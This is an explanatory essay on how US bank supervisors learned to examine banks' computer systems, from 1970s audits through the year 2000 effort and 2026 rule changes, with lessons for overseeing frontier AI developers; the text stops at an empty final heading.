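# What the history of bank technology examination suggests for supervising frontier AI developers

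## What do bank examiners do, and why compare them with overseers of AI developers?

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials who can demand a bank's internal information and use their own judgment in assessing it. American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed after the National Banking Act of 1863. Supervisors do much of this work through examinations, which are structured reviews of a single bank that end in a confidential report and usually a numerical rating. Since the 1970s examiners have reviewed banks' computer systems as well as their loans, and auditors have written many assessments of how well they did so. Those audits are relevant to the newer problem of how governments should oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current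 capability.

### How supervision differs from rule-writing

Bank supervisors deal with individual banks, mostly in private, whereas rules are public and apply to every bank in a class. Supervisors can also object to practices that no rule mentions. Most of what they tell a bank is not legally binding, but banks usually act on it.

The Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that this second function is needed because nobody can measure a bank's probability of failure the way an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney. A rule limiting that probability to, say, 1 percent would therefore be unenforceable. Regulators instead write rules about things they can observe, chiefly capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash).

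Banks then adjust to the rules. Under the first international capital standards, a line of credit lasting up to a year carried a risk weight of zero, while a longer one carried a weight of 50 percent. Soon a high share of credit lines lasted just under a year. The banks were complying, yet their credit lines were riskier as a group than the people who set the weights had assumed. Two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could see this happening, though the public could not, and they reported it.

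Supervision depends on both access and discretion. An investor reading a balance sheet can see what share of a bank's assets is commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank made them. An examiner can open the loan files. If the files reveal a problem that breaks no rule, the examiner needs discretion to respond. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all failed in spring 2023, after apparently complying with most of the rules that applied to them for most of the preceding period. Members of Congress, trade associations and the agencies themselves blamed supervision. Tarullo adds that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so almost any bank failure can look like a failure of supervision.

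Examiners' discretion has critics. In 2025 two federal agencies proposed to narrow what examiners may formally demand of a bank. One supporter of the proposal complained that examiners' demands had shifted decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision of individual banks. An opponent argued that the 2008 financial crisis had shown regulations failing to keep up with rapid changes in banks' products and practices. The agencies summarized both views when they published the final rule in the Federal Register (2026), and mostly sided with the supporters.

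### The agencies and their auditors

Several American bodies share the work, and which of them supervises a bank depends largely on the bank's charter.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Grants federal charters to national banks and some savings institutions, then supervises them |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insures deposits; supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
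| Federal Reserve | The central bank; supervises state-chartered banks that belong to its system, and bank holding companies |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Supervises credit unions |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Supervised savings institutions until 2011, when the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve took over its work |
| Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) | The agencies' joint council; recommends common examination standards and runs schools for examiners |
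| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits federal agencies for Congress |
| Inspectors general | Independent auditors inside federal agencies |

State banking departments also examine the banks they charter, often alternating with a federal agency.

The auditors matter here because the agencies treat examination reports as confidential supervisory information. In 2026 the FDIC and the OCC both proposed allowing some disclosures without prior approval (Morrison Foerster, *Monthly Deposits*, 2026). Since 1991 an inspector general has had to investigate every bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, with access to the confidential files and the supervisors involved. Tarullo cautions that these reviews overwhelmingly concern small banks, since governments have generally kept large ones from failing. The reviews also begin from a failure, which makes missed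 warnings easier to see than successful interventions. Audits of whole examination programs partly correct for that because they sample routine cases.

### An examination from start to finish

The FDIC must examine each bank it supervises at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for certain small banks. In September 2026, federal regulators estimated that a change in the law might let up to 188 community banks use the longer cycle (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). An examiner-in-charge runs each examination. Most examiners are generalists who assess a bank's overall condition, while others are specialists trained mainly in information technology (IT).

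*Implementation of the FDIC's Information Technology Risk Examination (InTREx) Program* (2023), an audit by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes the IT part of the process. Before examiners visit, the bank fills in a questionnaire about its systems, and examiners use the answers to place it at one of three levels of complexity. A bank that runs its critical processing in-house, or processes data for other institutions, presents more risk than one that does neither. The level determines who leads the IT review.

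That person sends the bank a list of documents to supply and uses them to set the scope, the areas that deserve most attention. The team then follows a work program, a written set of procedures (InTREx at the FDIC since 2016). The examiners read the bank's risk assessments and other records, interview its staff and write a comment under each procedure. They must complete every procedure but may choose how deeply to go. For instance, they may skip the controls on source code at a bank that neither writes nor uses custom software.

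The examiner may then test the bank's controls, for example by taking a list of former employees and checking that the bank has closed their accounts. FDIC procedures leave such tests to the examiner's discretion and allow reliance on tests run by the bank's internal or external auditors. An examiner can therefore finish an ordinary IT examination having relied heavily on documents the bank wrote, explanations its staff gave and tests that somebody else performed. This reliance weakens the result more when the examiner knows too little to notice that an explanation is wrong.

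The team turns its comments into ratings and writes the report of examination, which gives the bank's board the ratings, the reasons for them, any recommendations and management's response. Examiners record serious weaknesses as supervisory findings, which are written demands that the bank fix something. For years the FDIC called its most serious findings "matters requiring board attention". Morgan Lewis' *OCC FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) noted that a joint OCC and FDIC rule, in force since November 2, 2026, ended that category. Both agencies now issue "matters requiring attention" under one standard.

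The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets a demanding standard. A practice qualifies if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and the departure has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. An actual violation of banking law is enough by itself. For lesser weaknesses, examiners may offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank may decline. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), the Federal Reserve did not join the rulemaking but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

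The rule's wording matters for technology because an unpatched server causes a bank no financial loss until somebody breaks in. Opponents of the rule argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the opponents had not shown this link and that the claim did not match supervisory experience. Examiners can still write up the server, but they must now either make a reasoned case that it could cause material financial harm or identify a legal violation.

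If a bank doesn't address a finding, or the problem is serious enough to begin with, the agency can take enforcement action. It can remove officials, impose fines, order the bank to stop a practice or, at the extreme, end its deposit insurance. At first the FDIC could only end a bank's insurance, a step so drastic that it was often unattractive. Congress added powers to issue cease-and-desist orders and remove officials in 1966, and to impose fines in 1978.

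### From an IT rating to an insurance premium

Two rating systems recur throughout the audits, and both run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). CAMELS covers the whole bank. Its letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk; examiners rate each of the six and then give the bank a composite rating. The Uniform Rating System for Information Technology, or URSIT, covers the bank's IT, and its scale runs from "strong" to "critically deficient". It has four components:

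- Audit: whether the bank's internal and external auditors detect IT risks and report them to the board in time.
- Development and acquisition: how well the bank chooses, builds, installs and maintains its systems.
- Management: how well the board and executives plan and control IT, including contracts with outside suppliers.
- Support and delivery: whether the systems run reliably and securely.

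The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner's *Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT)* directs examiners to weigh the four components' relative importance and the relationships among them, rather than simply average the four ratings. A bank with a composite rating of 1 performs strongly in every respect and has only minor weaknesses, which it can easily correct in the normal course of business.

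A bank's IT rating indirectly affects its deposit insurance premium. If examiners find that a small bank has never tried to restore its systems from backup, and that its auditors have never asked about it, they might rate the bank 3 for audit, 3 for support and delivery, and 3 for IT overall. The examiner-in-charge considers the overall IT rating when rating the bank's management under CAMELS, and might downgrade management from 2 to 3. The management rating counts toward the CAMELS composite, and the FDIC uses CAMELS ratings to set the premium. For banks with less than about $10 billion in assets, the formula combines the ratings with financial data. For larger banks, it also includes measures of how well the bank would withstand stress and how much its failure would cost the insurance fund.

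Each step from a bank's IT rating to its premium involves judgment, so a poor rating may or may not change the premium. However, when the agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025, they found that management influenced the composite more than any of the other five components did, particularly in recent years. The FFIEC published that result in the Federal Register (2026) in May, alongside a proposal to weaken the connection between IT findings and the composite. Findings from specialty reviews, including those of information systems, would affect CAMELS ratings only if they bear on a bank's overall financial condition, pose material financial risk or reflect significant breaches of law. The proposal would also delete the existing instruction that examiners give management "special consideration" in the composite.

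The FFIEC argued that procedural complaints had lowered ratings at banks in no financial danger. It conceded that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect ratings, and that a neglected risk might later become material. Some commenters instead wanted to make technology a separate CAMELS component, according to Jauquet, Denson and colleagues' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced a final version that keeps the basic structure of CAMELS and focuses ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. Each agency must still adopt it. OCC examiners will use the old system until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

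### Why compare banks with AI developers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier AI developers. Their main products are models, computer systems that acquire their abilities through training on very large amounts of data. Because nobody programs those abilities line by line, even the developer has to run structured tests, called model evaluations, to learn what a new model can do or tends to do.

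Some writers on AI policy have already inferred from similarities between the two fields that bank supervision is worth studying. In both, officials must judge complex private technology that the firm understands better than they do. A bank knows the quality of its loans and the state of its servers, and an AI developer holds the training records, internal test results and unreleased models. Rules also go out of date quickly in both fields. After the 2023 bank failures, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, warned in a passage quoted by Tarullo that rules are static by nature, can overlook technological developments and may give supervisors "false comfort". A rule for AI developers that named particular tests or thresholds would probably face the same difficulty, and firms would have the same reason to adjust to whatever officials measured.

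The record of bank supervision is useful because bank agencies have spent half a century trying to judge technology from outside the firms that run it, and the agencies' auditors wrote down much of what went wrong. This doesn't make bank supervision a model to copy. Tarullo thinks it is prone to periodic, significant failure, even under agency leaders who believe in supervision.

That record raises three questions. The first is whether a public agency can hire, train and keep enough people who understand the technology, since legal access to a system is of little use to an official who cannot interpret it. The second is how far to direct those people with checklists and how far to trust their judgment. Senior officials struggle to monitor what examiners do inside a bank, so they standardize the work, but Tarullo argues that this may discourage the judgment that justifies having supervisors.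 The third is whether supervisors can avoid capture, which is a drift toward the interests or outlook of the firms they oversee. The risk arises because supervision requires close and repeated contact with a firm, and because an examiner who must rely on the firm's engineers to explain its systems is poorly placed to contradict them.

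## How did bank supervisors first learn to examine computers?

American banks moved much of their bookkeeping from paper ledgers to computers during the 1960s and 1970s. *Federal Supervision of State and National Banks*, by GAO head Elmer Staats (1977), reported that more than 85 percent of banks used computers to process their accounting and financial records. At some banks, computers supported every operation. Many other banks had too little work to justify buying a computer, so they hired service centers, which processed the banks' records on their own machines and often ran standard programs for many similar customers.

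As early as 1962, Congress let supervisors examine companies that did work for banks, through the Bank Service Corporation Act (now the Bank Service Company Act). Supervisors still use this power. An FDIC timeline describes the law as also a way for small institutions to compete with large banks' technology by investing together in service companies.

Building a staff to use that power took much longer. The FDIC began examining banks' computer operations in 1970, eight years after the act. At the end of 1975 it had about 1,700 examiners for 8,594 banks, according to Staats's *Highlights of a Study of Federal Supervision of State and National Banks* (1977). In 1978 it authorized 24 positions for computer examiners, roughly one for every 360 of those banks, although other examiners with some computer training probably shared the work. This suggests that a law giving officials access to AI developers'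 systems may come years before the staff who can use that access.

### From counting assets to checking controls

In the early 1970s, bank examiners still spent much of their time on verification. Junior members of a team counted cash and listed securities while the examiner-in-charge judged the quality of the loans. Such checks reveal less about a computerized bank. If a program calculates the interest on 20,000 savings accounts, recalculating 50 balances verifies only those 50. An examiner learns something about all 20,000 by examining the safeguards auditors call internal controls: who can change the program, who approves the changes and who compares the totals afterward.

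The OCC moved toward this second approach after 1974, when Comptroller James Smith commissioned an outside study of the agency's practices. The OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision* credits that study with a shift from verifying assets to analyzing banks' systems and risks. The OCC also stopped making surprise examinations in 1977.

Staats recommended that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve make a similar change, with examiners reviewing a bank's controls and policies before deciding how closely to look at everything else. He thought that examining the bank's computer operations would help them find the weak areas. Both agencies replied that they already worked this way. The GAO had found no sign of it in the examination reports, but the FDIC said its reviews at small banks were informal and so harder for auditors to detect.

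Supervisors had three reasons for examining computers separately. Managers' reports and the bank's accounts were only as accurate as the data processing behind them, a bank might be unable to function if its computers stopped, and computers made large embezzlements possible. The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Supervision* states that by the early 1980s examiners concentrated on internal controls and physical security, and that the potential for computer theft had grown at least as fast as banks' reliance on computers.

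The agencies called this work electronic data processing (EDP) examination, and they relied heavily on questionnaires. Each agency had written its own EDP handbook, but regional offices decided how much any examination would cover. The time and staff they assigned depended on the bank's size, how automated it was and whether qualified examiners were available. OCC and FDIC examiners mostly answered "yes" or "no" to set questions, while Federal Reserve examiners answered similar questions in prose.

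Staats objected more to how the agencies used the questionnaires than to the questionnaires themselves. They sent the bank every completed questionnaire, including those that disclosed no deficiency, so its managers had to pick out the problems themselves. He recommended that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve write shorter reports covering the problems, the corrections needed and any necessary explanation. The FDIC saw no need for a new report because its form already had a summary page. The Federal Reserve also defended its report, but said it was preparing a revised version and reviewing its procedures, particularly those for internal controls.

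### What auditors thought of examiners' skills

The GAO had no legal authority to audit the OCC or the Federal Reserve, and had long disputed its access to the FDIC's examination reports. The agencies agreed to open their files in April 1976, after several congressional committees asked for a study. The GAO's staff then reviewed records on more than 900 banks and sent a questionnaire to 1,678, of which 1,501 replied.

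About a quarter of the bankers surveyed rated senior examiners' understanding of data processing as borderline or inadequate. Only 11 percent gave such ratings for trust and international banking, the other specialized fields in the survey. The results were similar for all three agencies. Bankers' opinions are an imperfect measure of examiners' competence, because a banker may know little about computers or resent a critical examiner. But these problems affect the ratings in every field, so the gap between fields is more informative than the figures themselves. Many examiners also told the GAO that they wanted more training in data processing, as well as in law and accounting.

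Most recruits came straight from college, and most had business-related degrees, so the agencies had to teach computing themselves. The FDIC ran three EDP schools for examiners at different stages of their careers, and the OCC held one school a year. The Federal Reserve held none in 1975 or 1976, though it planned one for 1977. Staats recommended more training and suggested that the agencies combine their schools, which covered much the same topics.

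Some of the people the agencies trained soon left. Examiner turnover was about 10 percent in 1973–75, and the share of leavers hired by commercial banks ranged from 29 percent at the FDIC to 41 percent at the OCC. In 1974 and 1975, 19 senior FDIC examiners and 24 from the OCC joined banks they had recently examined. Staats considered the numbers too small to threaten examiners' objectivity, provided the agencies kept rotating the people in charge and reviewing their reports. These figures cover all examiners, so they do not show whether computer specialists were especially likely to leave.

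### How the agencies shared their computer examiners

A service center could serve banks under several supervisors. If a center kept the books of some national banks and some state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, both the OCC and the FDIC had reason to examine it. If they examined it separately, two teams of scarce specialists would inspect the same machines.

In 1978 the agencies published a joint policy on examining data centers, scheduling the work and distributing the reports. By 1983 they were examining shared centers jointly or taking turns. They had also started a separate program, in 1982, for companies that processed data across several regions. FFIEC's *Interagency EDP Examination, Scheduling And Distribution Policy* (1991), which replaced the earlier policies, sets out the arrangement in its mature form. It assigns responsibility according to who runs a center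 and which institutions use it:

| Data center | Who examines it |
|---|---|
| Run by an insured bank or its subsidiary | The bank's federal supervisor |
| Run by a holding company, serving one class of institution | The supervisor of that class |
| Run by a holding company, serving several classes | The relevant supervisors, jointly or in rotation |
| Independent | The customers' supervisor; if there are several, they work jointly or in rotation |
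| Large servicer in the multiregional program | The relevant supervisors, jointly, on a national schedule |

Regional officials from the OCC and the FDIC would meet by December 1 to plan the coming examinations of the Ohio center. If both agencies had examiners available, they would send a joint team, divide the work among its EDP examiners and agree on a single report. If the team could not agree, officials in Washington would decide. If the agencies could not arrange a joint visit, one would examine the center on behalf of both for two years, and then the other would take over. If the center received a poor rating, joint examinations would resume until it improved.

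The multiregional program covered companies whose failure could disrupt many institutions at once, or that handled work from data centers in different parts of the country. A committee in Washington chose the companies and published a schedule each September. No agency could lead more than two consecutive examinations of the same company. At least 60 days before an examination began, the lead agency had to study the company and report how many examiners the work would need. A company rated 1 or 2 received a full examination every 24 months, one rated 3 every 18 months, and one rated 4 or 5 every 12 months. Examiners could visit or ask for progress reports in between.

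One stated purpose of the policy is to use examiners efficiently, and the rotation and the longer intervals for better-rated companies both serve it. But when one agency examined a center for all of them, the others also missed whatever it overlooked, at least until the next rotation. Any agency could still conduct its own examination, but doing so used up the staff time that the policy was meant to save.

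Banks that used a center learned only part of what its examiners had found. If the center's rating was 4 or 5, the agencies had to send the examiners' comments to every insured customer. Otherwise, each agency decided whether to send them to the institutions it supervised. The agencies removed proprietary details and warned customers that the comments did not satisfy audit requirements, so a bank still had to arrange its own checks on the company holding its records.

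### A common rating and handbook

In October 1978 the agencies introduced a uniform rating for data-processing operations, the forerunner of URSIT, because they needed a common scale to rely on one another's judgments of shared centers. In 1980 the FFIEC, which had begun work the year before, published the first joint EDP examination handbook. Until then, examiners from different agencies could use different manuals at the same center.

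The agencies had much more trouble agreeing on ordinary bank examinations. GAO's *Despite Recent Improvements, Bank Supervision Could Be More Effective and Less Burdensome* (1982) found that bank supervision as a whole had improved since 1976, as the agencies adopted new procedures and systems for gathering data and identifying problems. But GAO's *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council Has Made Limited Progress* (1984) concluded that the FFIEC had done little to make examinations uniform. Its most important project, a study of how the agencies' examinations differed, had ended without producing common policies or procedures. The council had taken 11 binding actions on examinations, but these covered peripheral matters or duties on which Congress had already given the agencies nearly identical instructions.

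The council also could not teach a basic examination course at its schools because its members examined banks differently. Instead, it offered courses in subjects such as management, instructor training and international banking. Neither the students nor the council's education manager rated the international banking course highly.

The credit union supervisor, the NCUA, argued that the GAO was asking the wrong question, since nobody had shown that uniform examinations were more effective. The GAO replied that it had assessed whether the council was fulfilling its mandate from Congress, not whether uniformity was needed. The NCUA's objection is reasonable for ordinary examinations, since an agency can examine its own banks in its own way without much inconvenience to the others. Shared data centers were different because two agencies often had to agree on one report about one set of machines.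 This need probably explains why the agencies had a common rating and handbook for computers while they were still arguing about examinations in general.

### Fewer examiners in the 1980s

The OCC began to lose examiners just as the agencies were settling their common methods. The Carter and Reagan administrations both restricted federal hiring, and in 1981 the government froze the number of examiners. The OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision* says the examination staff then shrank by 20 percent through attrition while the number of troubled banks rose.

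The OCC had expected computers to make up some of the difference. It relied more on monitoring banks remotely, through the financial data they reported, and less on visiting them. By the end of the decade, after a wave of bank failures, the agency had concluded that remote monitoring was a useful supplement to visits but could not replace them. It also stationed examiners inside the 11 largest banks.

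The bank failures of the 1980s arose mainly from real estate lending, loans to developing countries and a decline in the energy industry, so they are not evidence of poor computer examination. But the decade does show how a government-wide hiring limit can shrink a specialized workforce while its workload grows. Congress removed one obstacle to staffing in 1989 by freeing the OCC from civil service limits on pay and benefits, which allowed the agency to offer salaries comparable to those at other financial regulators and banks.

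### The Bank of New York failure

The most dramatic computer failure of the period happened in 1985 at the Bank of New York, one of four institutions that handled most US Treasury securities trades for the major Wall Street brokers. When a broker's client sold a bond, the bank received it over the Federal Reserve's electronic network, and the Federal Reserve automatically took the price from the bank's account. The bank then delivered the bond to the buyer and got the money back, so if its account was overdrawn during the day, it was usually only briefly.

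On Wednesday, November 20, the bank handled a record number of transfers. When the day's volume reached 32,000 transactions, a flaw caused recently installed software to fail. Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, explain that the failure damaged the database that showed the bank where to send each security. On Thursday securities kept arriving, and the Federal Reserve kept charging the bank for them, but the bank could not deliver them and collect payment.

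The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not learn until Thursday afternoon that the Bank of New York could not deliver securities. Early that day the bank had sent what looked like a routine message that it was still finishing Wednesday's work, and at about 11:30 a.m. it reported a software problem. By 2:15 p.m. the bank's overdraft had passed $20 billion, and by 8:30 p.m. it was nearly $30 billion. The New York Fed kept its payment network open until 2:15 a.m. to give the bank time to deliver what it could and borrow elsewhere.

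The bank still needed an overnight loan of $22.6 billion, equal to 150 percent of its assets and the largest the Federal Reserve had ever made through its regular lending facility for banks. The loan was fully secured, largely by the undelivered Treasury securities. The bank had also miscalculated its position, which left it another $1 billion overdrawn. On Friday it overdrew a further $2 billion by 11 a.m., and the New York Fed stopped accepting securities for it for about an hour and a half. Other firms then became less willing or able to trade securities among themselves. The bank repaired its system and repaid the money later that day.

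Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, blamed "something in the nature of a glitch", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'*. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Volcker (1985) argued that making such systems completely safe would cost more than the market could bear. He also said that competition pushed banks to minimize costs and that the Federal Reserve had a responsibility to push the other way. He discussed stronger backup systems, limits on daytime overdrafts and a higher interest rate on large loans that a bank needed because of its own computer problems. He added that careful supervision of participants might seem "mundane" and "tedious" until something went wrong.

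Ennis and Price set out the argument for that pressure. If a bank expects the Federal Reserve to rescue it after a breakdown, it has less reason to pay for testing and backup sites, and its customers have less reason to look for a more reliable bank. The Federal Reserve can respond by charging more for the rescue or by supervising the bank's systems. Ennis and Price think that well-designed financial incentives are likely to work better than regulation alone. They also doubt that every such breakdown calls for intervention, since all the participants had contracts with one another and could have bargained over reliability in advance.

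The failure probably did not change how examiners worked. The immediate debate was about lending and overdrafts, and the agencies did not issue their joint policy on contingency planning until July 1989. That was nearly four years later, which makes a direct response less likely but does not rule one out. It is also unclear whether an examination in 1985 would have caught the flaw. An examiner checking internal controls could have asked whether the bank had tested its new software at volumes well above those of its busiest day, but finding the 32,000-transaction limit would have required someone to run that test or read the program.

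### What was in place by 1996

By the late 1980s, banking technology had moved well beyond the central computer rooms of the 1970s, and an FFIEC list of the agencies' joint policies shows guidance starting to catch up. The agencies issued a policy on computing by ordinary bank employees in January 1988, one on large integrated financial software that November, one on contingency planning in 1989, and one on contracts with data-processing companies in January 1990. In January 1992, the OCC sent its examiners the revised rules for joint examinations, titled *Interagency EDP Examination, Scheduling, and Report Distribution Policy* (1992).

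The agencies collected this material in a handbook for examiners. In September 1996 the FFIEC (1996) announced a new edition, renamed the *Information Systems Examination Handbook*, which expanded and replaced one published two years earlier. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the NCUA and the Office of Thrift Supervision sponsored it jointly. It remained in effect until November 2004, by which time FDIC's *FFIEC Information Technology Examination Handbook* (2004) described it as outdated.

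Supervisors thus had legal access to banks' data-processing companies, a way to share specialists, a common handbook and a common rating. But the rating dated from October 1978, before most banks had personal computers, and the agencies did not revise it until 1999, in the last months of their work on the year 2000 problem. A well-rated data-processing company could also go two years between full examinations, although new software could fail soon after installation, as the Bank of New York's had.

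Supervisors also lacked a good measure of whether their computer examinations worked. The GAO had at least tried to measure this for ordinary examinations. Its 1977 study reviewed 30 bank failures and found that in 21 of them the agencies had identified the bank's problems at least two years before it closed. Staats offered no comparable figure for computer faults. His evidence on computer examinations came from bankers' opinions, training schedules and the contents of reports. This could show a shortage of skill, but not how many faults examiners had missed.

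## What did the year 2000 deadline show about building expertise quickly?

In the late 1990s, bank supervisors needed many more technical examiners than they had, and knew exactly when they would need them. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of each year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. On January 1, 2000, such a program might miscalculate interest, reject a valid bank card as expired, or stop working.

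Five federal agencies shared the job of making sure that banks fixed their systems in time. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), the agencies had more than 22,000 financial institutions, service providers and software vendors to oversee in September 1998, with less than 16 months left.

### Five phases of work

*Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Brock, 1998) traces the agencies' joint effort to June 1996, when they first wrote to bank executives about the problem. In a second letter, in May 1997, the agencies divided the work into five phases and told banks to list their main computer functions and set priorities by September 30, 1997. Banks were to finish reprogramming and begin testing their most important systems by the end of 1998. The agencies later set June 30, 1999, as the target for completing all tests.

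OTS, which supervised about 1,200 savings institutions known as thrifts, organized its examinations around these phases. Its director, Seidman (1999), in *Testimony on the Office of Thrift Supervision’s Year 2000 Examination Efforts*, described the schedule:

| Phase | What a thrift had to do | How OTS examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Put senior people in charge and inform the board | Reviewed documents off-site, summer and fall 1997 |
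| Assessment | List the affected systems and decide which to fix first | Same review, then a visit |
| Renovation | Rewrite or replace faulty programs and equipment | Visited between November 1997 and June 1998 |
| Validation | Test the corrected systems | Visited between August 1998 and March 1999 |
| Implementation | Put the corrected systems into use | Planned follow-up examinations by September 1999 |

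From June 1997 to March 1999, OTS carried out more than 3,700 of these examinations. That was three for every thrift, plus 190 shorter visits, mostly to thrifts with known weaknesses. Its IT specialists also led or joined 300 examinations of service providers and software vendors.

In each of the first two rounds, about 15 percent of thrifts initially fell short. Examiners cited incomplete plans, poor monitoring of vendors and too few resources, but Seidman thought the common cause was that senior managers and directors did not take the problem seriously. From the second round, examiners rated each thrift's progress "satisfactory", "needs improvement" or "unsatisfactory". If a thrift received either of the lower ratings, OTS officials met its board, required a dated plan for corrections and sent examiners back to check. Examiners gave 171 thrifts one of the lower ratings in the second round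 and raised 161 of them to satisfactory at follow-up examinations.

By March 1999 almost 96 percent of thrifts had a satisfactory rating. The rating meant that a thrift had an acceptable plan and was making adequate progress, not that its systems were ready. A thrift could miss a target date and keep the rating if the delay was minor and had a sensible reason. Weiss Ratings, a private firm, found that about a third of the banks and thrifts answering its survey had missed a deadline. Seidman objected that the respondents had selected themselves and that the dates were never absolute. Both results could be accurate, since the survey counted missed deadlines and the rating was based on plans and progress.

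### Stretching a small number of specialists

OTS had 24 IT examiners in March 1998. They examined about 250 thrifts with in-house or complex systems, worked with other agencies on about 260 vendors' computer centers, and advised the 84 generalists who were examining the other 1,000 or so thrifts (Brock, 1998).

This arrangement was workable because most thrifts did not write their own software. Almost 90 percent of the entries in OTS's examination database were for thrifts that relied on outside companies for data processing and related services. Generalist examiners at these thrifts reviewed plans, progress reports and test results, and asked whether managers were keeping track of their vendors. They did not have to read code. Specialists could concentrate on the vendors, where one faulty system might affect hundreds of institutions.

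The vendor examinations led to some of the clearest interventions. When one data center of a major service provider fell behind, the agencies made the company agree in March 1999 to have its corrected system running by July 11. If it missed that date, it had to notify every client institution and let any of them leave without a financial penalty. A smaller provider, which examiners had rated unsatisfactory, liquidated its assets, and all its clients moved to other companies.

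OTS expanded its training with each round. For the third, it trained all its IT examiners, along with 170 generalists and their supervisors. It trained more generalists than it expected to need so that it would have a reserve if problems emerged. The course used materials shared by the agencies, with added sessions on testing, accounting and enforcement. The examiners then worked full time on the year 2000 problem. They typically completed several examinations per round, so they could compare one thrift with the next.

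Examiners also filled in a color-coded form after each examination. Red answers were warnings, and just one, such as an answer that renovation was critically behind, could be enough for an unsatisfactory rating. Regional staff compared the form with the examiner's proposed rating and investigated any mismatch. This gave new examiners a second check on their judgment while they were learning.

More than 300 OTS employees worked on or supported these examinations in 1998, for a total of almost 100,000 hours. That is about eight weeks per person, or roughly 50 people working all year. OTS assigned many people to the task for part of their time rather than building a permanent staff of 300 technical examiners.

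The Federal Reserve also brought in examiners from other disciplines. It had 73 IT examiners for 1,618 institutions, and only 31 of them worked full time, according to GAO's report on the Federal Reserve (1998). It trained another 106 examiners to help, most of them part time. The Federal Reserve (1998) told Congress that more than 225 examiners were supporting the work by September 1998. Some of its regional Reserve Banks also paid bonuses to hire or keep key staff, according to GAO's follow-up.

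The NCUA started with much less. Brock (1997) found that it was hiring a single data-processing auditor to help examine thousands of credit unions, though it also planned to train about one in eight of its examiners as year 2000 specialists. It later hired three IT officers and paid an accounting firm to review 35 of the largest data processors and 25 large credit unions.

### What GAO criticized

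The agencies started late. Under GAO's schedule, organizations should have begun work by January 1996 and finished assessing their systems by the summer of 1997. The agencies sent their first letter in June 1996, and the three that Brock had reviewed by March 1998 did not finish their initial survey of institutions until November or December 1997. This left less time for the later phases, which were technically harder and might require further repairs if a test failed.

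The agencies' guidance was also late. In May 1997 they told banks to start preparing contingency plans in case a repaired system still failed, but they did not publish instructions until May 1998. One agency then found that some community banks had no plans because they had been waiting for the instructions. The Federal Reserve also began detailed examinations in mid-1997 before training its examiners for them, and did not start its year 2000 course until January 29, 1998. In the next round, it trained its examiners before most of the visits.

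The early examinations also collected too little information. Brock (1998) testified that the FDIC had conducted its first assessment largely by telephone. For the visits that followed, its examiners had a questionnaire for asking whether a bank had identified its critical systems and set a reasonable budget, but not whether it had a testing strategy or a contingency plan. The joint guidance set dates by which banks should be "well into" one phase or have "largely" completed another, but did not define either term. FDIC officials planned to rely on examiners' judgment to assess each bank's progress. Brock agreed that judgment was necessary, but argued that examiners would judge better with more facts. The FDIC later issued fuller instructions and went back to banks with more detailed questions.

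Regulators needed common definitions to compare institutions' readiness across agencies. Three agencies reported that more than 5,000 institutions nationwide were not adequately addressing the year 2000 problem. Of these, 4,862 were credit unions that the NCUA considered behind on at least one activity, while the OTS counted only about 170 thrifts that it considered at high risk. Because the criteria differed, it is hard to tell from these figures whether credit unions were in worse shape than thrifts.

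Brock also found that none of the agencies whose staffing he examined had properly worked out how many technical examiners it needed. OTS was adding four to its 24 but had not analyzed whether 28 would be enough. It told GAO that people with the right skills were very hard to find. The Federal Reserve had asked its Reserve Banks to plan the next round of examinations without asking whether they had the specialists to carry it out. According to GAO's follow-up, the NCUA never did the calculation because officials said they had neither the time nor the resources to build a large technical staff, whatever the answer was.

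This reply is understandable, but an estimate would still have helped the NCUA decide how much work to contract out. Brock worried that an agency short of specialists would either fall behind schedule or examine less thoroughly. He also warned that generalists might misjudge whether a thrift was ready, especially in the later phases. There is some evidence that the generalists coped. Seidman quoted an audit by the Treasury Department's inspector general, which found OTS staff "knowledgeable" about the problem and OTS examinations generally consistent with the joint guidance. The audit also suggested that OTS give examiners more guidance on ratings and make its enforcement more consistent.

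### What the examiners left undone

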